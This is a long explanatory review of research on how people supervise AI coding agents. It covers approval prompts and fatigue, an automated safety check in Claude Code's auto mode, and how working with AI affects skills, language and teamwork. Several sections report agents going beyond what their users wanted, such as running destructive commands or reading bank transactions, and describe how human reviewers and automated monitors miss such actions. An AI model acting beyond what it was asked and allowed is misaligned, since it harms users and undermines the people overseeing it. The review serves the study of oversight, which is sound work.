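Using both the check and human review would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but people caught only 5.2% of the commands that the check let through, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

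People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's detection rate stayed flat. Complacency and approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random, and the testers who got through many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early on, people missed about five dangerous commands in six, so long sessions explain only part of the failure.

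The prompts themselves may explain some of the rest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and file systems, and in 31 of them the user had approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The rarity of dangerous commands probably matters too, since each tester saw just one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research in which people detected fewer signals as the signals became rarer and as they had to keep watch for longer.

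Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and without one the 89% is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked every action would score 100%. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its design and testing, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

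Anthropic sells Claude Code and chose the experiment's commands, comparison and measures. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving, so 13.6% may understate how often developers catch a threat to their own projects. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the figure could also be too high.

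Higher stakes may not make people supervise agents more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. For six of seven types of action, the 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the job.

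An independent experiment shows that people can review agents' actions much more effectively under different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. The session was short, overreach was common, and the prompts described each action in plain words, with the recipient or amount. Any of these could account for the difference from 13.6%.

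### Which decisions should people review?

Results from Yan's other two groups give little support to the idea that asking people less often remedies approval fatigue. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. In the other, participants first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. These results suggest that people need better questions as well as fewer of them. However, eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about long sessions.

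Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most permission requests are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users who reject a plan may simply want something else, rather than see a danger in it. That is a good reason to ask them about plans, because they know what they want, while an automated check can often determine whether a particular command is destructive. Anthropic's earlier analysis of coding sessions similarly found that users made most of the planning decisions but few of the decisions about execution.

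Developers seem to want questions of this kind. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In the *Hedwig* (2026) survey of 21 experienced users, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Some platforms are already moving from simple approve-or-reject prompts towards reviewing plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

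An agent may not follow the plan it presents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Someone who approves a sound plan and then stops watching will miss any departure from it. It therefore makes sense for people to decide on goals, limits and irreversible steps, and for an automated check to screen the agent's commands. It is not known whether people would catch a dangerous step more often in a plan than in a single command. An experiment could test this by putting the same step in both.

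### Less watching, or a different kind of watching?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code use, found that as users gained experience, they turned on full automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it next stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

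Anthropic interprets the two changes together as a shift in strategy: new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On its own, the first change looks like growing complacency. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and notes that the product started everyone on manual approval, so users could only move towards less of it. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

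Part of the rise in interruptions could reflect how users make corrections. Users who approve each action can correct the agent by rejecting a request, but under automatic approval they have to interrupt it. The overall interruption rate could therefore rise even if the rate within each mode stayed the same, because more sessions used automatic approval. If the share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40%, and sessions in both modes had similar numbers of turns, an overall rise from 5% to 9% would require users to interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval. That gap seems too large for the shift to automatic approval to be the whole explanation, but checking would require interruption rates for each mode.

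Interruptions are also weak evidence of vigilance. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% when the user had already received enough help. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Fewer interventions can mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled.

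Surveys give some support to both readings. Experienced AI users stand out for planning in their opening messages and checking more robustly, according to research cited in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others did. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

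All of this evidence is self-reported, and self-reports of how much people delegate are unreliable. In the small study *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), how much people said they delegated did not match what they did on an unfamiliar task, and novices overstated their own involvement.

Developers' reasons for intervening suggest that each of the two readings may be right about different errors. In the same survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may well become better at noticing that an agent is off course but worse at noticing one dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones.

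To tell whether experienced users are growing complacent or have found a better way to supervise, researchers need to measure what users miss, which counts of approvals and interruptions don't show. With users' consent, they could place harmless simulated faults at random points in real projects, including both errors of direction and simulated dangerous commands. They would record which faults users caught, how soon, and how often users interrupted sound work. Following the same people from their first session to their several hundredth would avoid comparing those who stay with those who leave, and assigning the approval mode at random would remove the effect of the default setting. Detection should fall with experience if users are growing complacent, but hold steady or improve, at least for costly faults, if they have found a better strategy, even as they approve fewer individual actions.

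### When should an agent trust a person?

An agent also has to estimate how far to trust the person. It has to judge whether her instruction means what it seems to mean, whether her approval is informed, and whether she would do part of the work better. This estimate guides what the agent does next and, like a person's trust in an agent, can be well or badly calibrated.

An agent should ask about a doubtful instruction when the expected time lost to a misunderstanding is greater than the time lost to interrupting. If there is a 20% chance that the developer meant something else, and a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes, carrying on wastes six minutes on average, so a two-minute question is worth asking. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users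 interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops, though it may still ask at the wrong moments.

In one experiment, people and an AI labelled images more accurately together when the AI decided which images to hand over than when the people did. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested 449 people on 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels. The AI, an image classifier that gave a probability for each answer, labelled 77% correctly, and people alone averaged 71.7%. People who could pass images to the AI reached 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone and was worse than leaving everything to the AI. When the AI instead passed an image to a person whenever its probability of being right fell below 71.7%, the average human accuracy, the pairs reached 87.0%.

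People delegated sensibly among the easier images, but among the 41 hardest, how often they delegated had no relation to difficulty. In a second experiment, with 453 people, the researchers explained a good rule to one group, to keep only the images they felt certain about. Accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points, but it was still no better than the AI alone. The journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), attributes this to people's poor ability to judge what they know, which it calls metaknowledge. The participants were willing to use the AI, but they could not tell well enough when they needed it.

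However, nobody in the first experiment received work from the AI. The researchers calculated the 87.0% afterwards by combining the classifier's probabilities with the answers of people who had labelled every image. Someone who gets only the hard cases may tire, lose interest or resent the arrangement. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, recommends that agents that delegate take account of people's workload, trust and satisfaction. The classifier's confidence was also unusually accurate, with an average stated probability of 76.9% against an accuracy of 77%. Language models tend to be strongly overconfident when asked to state their confidence, according to *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026). The experiment therefore supports giving the decision to whichever party can better estimate when it will be wrong, which will not always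 be the AI.

Conformal prediction, one method for improving an agent's judgement, uses past cases to set how many possible answers the agent must keep so that the right one is among them, say, 90% of the time. A robot can then act when one interpretation of an instruction remains and ask for help when several do. This measures the agent's doubt about the task. Researchers have done much less work on estimating how reliable the person is. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only ten modelled uncertainty about the human, mostly through broad traits, self-reports or how often people accepted the AI's advice.

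An agent would need to keep updating its estimate of a person's reliability, because her reliability changes with how the agent treats her. Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous and that she approves every safe one. Her approval lowers the probability of danger from 1% to 0.83% if she catches 17% of the dangerous requests, as the testers did early in a session, but only to 0.95% if she catches 5%, as they did after 50 prompts. An agent that keeps asking for approval should therefore give each approval less weight than the last.

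## How does working with an agent change people's skills, language and teamwork?

A developer can catch an agent's mistake only if she knows enough to recognise it. If she hands most of her coding to the agent, she may lose some of that knowledge along with the habit of checking. She may also pick up the agent's vocabulary and deal differently with her colleagues. Only some of these changes last after people stop using the agent, and many studies can't show which, because they measure people only while they are using the AI or a few minutes afterwards.

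### What happens when people stop practising?

People keep a skill by using it, and they learn much of it by getting stuck and working out why. When an agent repairs a fault in the online shop, the developer gets working code but doesn't trace the fault herself. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid, such as a note or a calculator, to reduce mental work. Offloading does little harm when the aid is always available and its results don't need checking, but the developer has to judge the agent's code. An expert who delegates can lose a skill she already had, which is called deskilling, and a beginner who delegates may never acquire it.

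In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised experiment for Anthropic that tested whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. None of the 52 programmers had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with it, and half could consult a chat assistant that could write the full solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

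The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.39), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that the group without AI encountered and had to fix themselves.

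From screen recordings, they sorted the participants with AI into six patterns of use:

| What the participant did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the assistant repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
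| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. So what people did with the assistant may matter more than whether they had one. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able from the start. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered later. Shen and Tamkin did not test a coding agent, but they expect one to reduce learning further because its user needs to ask fewer questions.

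Larger experiments also found a difference between asking for answers and asking for help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had help from an AI assistant with access to the solutions. Everyone then did three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

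The second experiment screened people with a test before the AI was available, and the gap was smaller. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, and the group without AI solved 77% (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group again did worse, with 76% correct compared with 89% for the group without AI.

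Adults are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions within 15 minutes. Some participants may have made less effort because the AI disappeared without warning and nobody earned more for correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They did not follow participants long enough to find out whether this effect wears off within an hour or builds up over months of use.

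Evidence from longer periods is mixed. Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better in practice but 17% worse than the control group in an exam without AI. A tutor designed to support students' own work largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no loss. Beginners who had learned programming with an AI code generator did as well without it as those who had never had one. A week later, they did slightly but not significantly better.

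Convenience probably makes the problem worse. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked a simulated assistant for help more often when asking was easier. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask. A developer whose agent is already open in her project can ask for help with almost no effort.

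### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI.

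The Hospitalist reports that each of these experienced doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall in detection. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and a heavier workload could also lower detection. The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, but chance could also produce this pattern, since unusually high rates tend to drop back.

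*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, tested whether any loss of skill remains after the AI is removed. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after AI did not differ significantly from their rate before it. The six experienced doctors' rate stayed about the same, at 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after.

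Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the system's marks might search less thoroughly on days when it is off, then return to searching thoroughly after she stops using it altogether.

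The Norwegian results are also hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of skill as large as the one in Poland, where the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. Based on the 95% confidence intervals, the odds in Norway could have fallen by at most 21% for less experienced doctors and 24% for experienced ones between the period before AI and the period after it. But the trial counted growths by size, not type, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice since the first phase, which could hide some loss of skill.

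### When do people learn from AI?

Professional players of the board game Go have improved since computers overtook them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. The study used a strong Go program to simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision and compared the winning chances of the player's move with those of the program's choice. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, but it rose markedly after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and these new moves improved in quality more than their other moves did.

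The players could have memorised the computers' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at cases where memory would not help. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these had also improved. Moves after the twentieth had improved too, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

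Access to Go programs seems to have improved players' decisions more than the shock of AlphaGo's victory did. According to *Computers and chess masters*, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that the improvement began when a free Go program was released in early 2017. Decisions improved by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained most. Players in the Korean Army who had no access to the program did not improve significantly, but their peers with access did.

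Go players use these programs mainly for study and for reviewing games, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A player decides on a move alone, later sees what the program would have played, and has to play the next match without help. A coding agent usually produces the repair before the developer has tried to find one, and her job may never require her to work without it. The Norwegian doctors had to examine patients unaided in the last phase. Before that, the AI had marked growths during the examination rather than showing the doctors afterwards what they had missed. The less experienced doctors improved while the AI was on but showed no detectable lasting gain.

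Among people who enter online programming contests, progress with AI also varies with how they practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce any restriction on AI. Users whose records showed stronger signs of relying on AI generally improved more slowly, except for those who had also qualified for major contests that prohibit AI. This fits the idea that some people use AI in addition to practice and others use it instead of practice, although strong programmers may qualify for such contests and use AI well for the same reasons.

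A developer who wants to keep her skills could diagnose a fault before asking the agent to fix it, ask for a hint instead of a solution, and question the agent about code she doesn't understand. The form of the agent's explanations also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment in which people did better on their own after seeing contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with an alternative, than after seeing explanations of the AI's choice alone.

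Employers may not notice if their staff stop learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data record how people apply existing skills but contain little about how they form new ones. For example, Anthropic's figures on coding sessions show that experts get better results than novices, but not whether the novices are becoming experts. The paper also says that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

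### Belief offloading

People can also hand over the work of deciding what to believe. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using an outside resource, here an AI system, to form, maintain or revise a belief. It sets three conditions: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced (uptake), reasons from it or acts on it (formation), and keeps doing so later and in other situations (integration).

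Suppose the developer asks an agent to compare two payment services, reads the comparison and picks one. She has delegated the research but made the decision herself. Suppose instead that the agent remarks that one of the services is unreliable, and she avoids it for years and warns colleagues against it without ever checking. She has then offloaded the belief. She may not have intended to, and may well think she reached the view herself. One belief can also lead to others, for instance about which companies to trust.

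Guingrich and colleagues first say that all three conditions are necessary for belief offloading, but then allow that someone may already be offloading a belief before the third is met. Much of what people believe on the word of a doctor or a newspaper would also meet the three conditions. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system generates or frames a claim instead of only passing on a belief that someone else holds, but human advisers also generate and frame claims. A more practical difference is scale, because a change to one widely used model could shift the beliefs of millions of people in the same direction.

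The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not test it. Researchers could do so by randomly varying which of two equally good services an agent recommends. Months later, they could ask users, without the agent, which service they trust and why. If users still tended to trust the service the agent had recommended, and could give no other reason for trusting it, they would have offloaded that belief to the agent.

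### Do people start to talk like AI?

When two people talk, they tend to shift their vocabulary, tone and manner towards each other's, which linguists call accommodation. People may do the same with a machine that talks. The shift could last only while they deal with that partner, as when someone speaks more formally to a judge, or it could carry over into conversations with other people.

Words that language models overuse, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", became much more common in academic writing after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. That alone doesn't show that people have changed how they write, because many may have pasted in a model's output. Unscripted speech is better evidence. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, mostly from 2019 to 2021 and from 2023 to 2025.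 Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more frequent overall, a statistically significant increase, while their synonyms rose by only about 3%, which was not significant.

Among words that models favour, "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but the change was not significant, with only about 31 uses in the earlier sample and 50 in the later one.

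A larger study did find a clear rise in "delve". *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. The researchers estimated how common the word would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of other words that had followed a similar trend before its release. "Delve" rose well above this estimate in the academic talks (p = 0.010). Speakers often read such talks from scripts that an AI may have helped write, but the podcast results matched. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* puts the total at 740,000 hours of recordings and quotes one of the researchers, Levin Brinkmann, as saying people "unconsciously imitate and emulate others around them".

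Neither study can show which speakers used AI, or whether they picked up a word from a chatbot, from colleagues or from the news. Changes of topic could also matter. "Align" rose by 37% in Anderson and colleagues' sample, which included several technology podcasts, and AI alignment became a much more common subject in those years. Lex Fridman's podcast made up 21% of the words from the earlier period and 31% from the later one, so part of the change may reflect one host and his guests. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the cause remains unsettled. A convincing test would randomly assign people to use a model with a distinctive vocabulary, then record them talking to each other weeks after they stopped using it.

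### Five weeks with an AI teammate

In *Out of sync* (October 2026), Nixon, Choi and colleagues observed language and teamwork together over several weeks. They randomly assigned students on an undergraduate course to 17 teams, and each team spent about ten minutes a week in a group chat with an AI agent named Alex Ivy. The agent decided when to join in, for example when the group agreed very quickly or someone fell silent, and its makers limited it to about 30% of the turns. It kept the same role each week but did not remember individual students.

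In nine teams, a challenging agent asked "what if" questions and raised views the group had overlooked. In the other eight, a supportive agent invited quiet members to contribute and acknowledged remarks others had ignored, but it was told not to propose solutions or judge ideas. After each session, the students filled in a survey and recorded spoken reflections. The analysis covers 48 students and sessions one, two, four and five, because a technical fault spoiled the third. To see whether chance could explain a result, the researchers shuffled the two roles among the teams 10,000 times and counted how often a difference at least that large appeared.

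From the first session, students used more social language in replies to the supportive agent than other students did in replies to the challenging one. This difference stayed the same over the weeks, as accommodation would predict. But it was only marginally significant (p = 0.095), and the confidence interval was consistent with no difference. Students' replies to the agent also contained less agreement and less social language than their replies to teammates (p < 0.001 for both), so they did not treat it quite like another student.

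Students rated the agent more helpful in sessions when it wrote more (p = 0.0005), while their trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings. Nixon and colleagues interpret this as students continually adjusting their view of the agent to its behaviour. However, the amount an agent writes is a poor measure of its usefulness, so the students may have been responding to quantity. They rated the supportive agent less helpful in every session, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader".

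The students' view of their own teamwork changed more slowly. After each session they rated how well the team had combined ideas, built on each other's contributions and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive agent rated themselves lower than the other teams at first and higher by the end (p = 0.015). Their use of positive emotional words in the spoken reflections followed the same pattern (p = 0.017).

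An evaluation after the first session would have favoured the challenging agent on both helpfulness and teamwork. By the last session, teams with the supportive agent reported better teamwork than teams with the challenging agent, but they still rated their agent as less helpful. Helpfulness ratings alone would not have shown the change in teamwork, even after five weeks.

The supportive agent may have gradually taught its teams to include everyone, or the teams may have bonded over their annoyance with it. Some of the data support the second explanation, because the teams that rated their agent least helpful reported the largest improvement in teamwork (r = 0.64). With 17 teams, the researchers could not separate this relationship from the effect of the agent's role.

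The crossover may also partly reflect improvements to the supportive agent rather than the passage of time. The researchers revised both agents after the first session, partly because students felt that the agent contributed little. They argue that this does not distort the comparison because both versions changed at the same time and in similar ways, but the revision could still have helped the supportive agent more. Checking whether the pattern holds in sessions two, four and five alone would help test this.

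The study also had no teams without an agent, so it cannot show whether either version improved teamwork. The students rated their collaboration, but nobody measured the quality of their solutions. Nixon and colleagues tested these patterns in the same data where they found them, and they describe the tests as robustness checks rather than confirmation.

A follow-up could add teams with no agent and teams with an equally unhelpful agent that never invites quiet members to speak. If the teams with that second agent improved just as much, shared annoyance would be the better explanation. The researchers could then put the students into new teams without an agent to see whether they still drew in quiet members. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a trial on a broader version of this question. The trial, due to run until the end of December 2026, follows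 people over several months to find out whether prolonged use of language models changes what they expect of other people and how willing they are to help.

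## When do the two influences reinforce each other's errors?

A change in how people judge or write can reach the next version of an AI if its maker trains on what they produce. Suppose developers who review an agent's code slightly overrate short changes because they are quicker to read. The agent's maker trains a new model on their approvals, and the model writes changes that are even shorter than the reviewers would have chosen and that ignore rare cases. After months of reading little else, the reviewers start to see such code as normal. They then favour short changes more strongly, and the maker trains the next model on their new approvals.

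This feedback loop has four steps: people's judgements have a small bias (an error that leans the same way on average), the AI learns and enlarges it, people shift their judgements towards the AI's output, and these new judgements become training data. Laboratory experiments support the first three steps fairly well, but there is much less evidence about what happens when the AI is trained on the new judgements and the loop repeats.

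### How a small bias grows in the laboratory

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested the first three steps in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time (p = 0.017). Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when they chose it 56.7% of the time.

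The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It labelled 65.3% of new arrays "more sad", so a bias of about 3 percentage points had grown to 15. The same kind of classifier, trained on correct labels, was 96% accurate and had a bias of 1 point.

How much the bias grew depended on how noisy the labels were. When the researchers took correct labels and switched 3% of them towards "more sad", the classifier's bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", the classifier gave that answer every time, a bias of 50 points. If the faces don't help to predict the label, the best guess is always the more common answer. Inconsistent raters can therefore bias a classifier more than their own average bias suggests.

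Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone, with almost no bias (49.9% "more sad"). For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their own. They changed 32.7% of the answers that the classifier disagreed with. Their first answers also shifted toward "more sad", from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's, so they were not simply copying it.

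To find out whether a human partner would have the same effect, Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first group had. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about who or what they were working with:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Average shift towards "more sad" | Answers changed after a disagreement |
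|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| Classifier | Another person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

Participants were two to three times as likely to change an answer if they thought the disagreement came from an AI. The AI label also made their own judgement drift faster, but their judgement depended more on the answers they saw than on the label. The classifier was more biased than the human partners, so the comparison does not show that people would resist an equally biased person. Participants who believed that the classifier was a person still moved towards its answers.

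A second experiment showed that the same kind of learning can improve judgement. 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving right. They worked in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one that overestimated by about 25 points, and one that made random errors of the same average size. With the biased algorithm, people's own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-ups with 50 people each, participants used only one algorithm, for longer. The biased algorithm shifted estimates by 5.0 points, and the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points.

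Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was about equal. A developer who feels that an agent has not affected her judgement may therefore be wrong.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, and they picked a White man in 32.4% of trials before seeing these pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Hiring experiments cited in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) found a stronger effect. People working with a moderately biased model matched its racial preferences almost exactly.

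Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long these shifts last. They also did not test the fourth step, because they did not train a second classifier on the answers of people whom the first had influenced.

### A simple model of the loop

A short calculation shows what would happen if the loop kept going. It is an illustration and is not fitted to data. Let h be people's bias, g the factor by which the AI enlarges it, w the weight people give the AI, and c the share of the bias that outside evidence corrects in each round. The AI's bias is then gh. People move a fraction w of the way from h to gh, which adds w(gh − h), while outside evidence removes ch. Therefore

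next h = h × (1 − c + w(g − 1))

and the bias grows when w(g − 1) is greater than c.

Suppose that people start with a bias of 3 points, give the AI a weight of 0.2, and use an AI that enlarges bias by half (g = 1.5). Then w(g − 1) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the outcome depends on whether correction is above or below 10% a round:

| Round | Bias with c = 0.05 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
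| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Choosing less biased raters lowers h at the start, which makes every later value smaller but does not affect whether the bias grows. To affect that, someone has to change g, w or c.

An AI's maker can lower g by using more consistent labels, or by training on results that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether code passes a well-designed test. Users can lower w by giving the AI less weight. Asking them to answer first is not enough, because participants in the face experiment did that and still drifted. Customers' fault reports, checks by people who do not use the agent, and later evidence about whether a decision was right all raise c. These corrections help only if they reach the people whose judgements go into training.

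Lowering w is counterproductive when the AI is less biased than its users, because g is then below 1 and the term w(g − 1) is negative. An unbiased AI has g = 0, so with w = 0.2 and c = 0.05 the bias falls by 25% a round, and a higher w would make it fall faster. The model therefore supports calibrated trust rather than general distrust.

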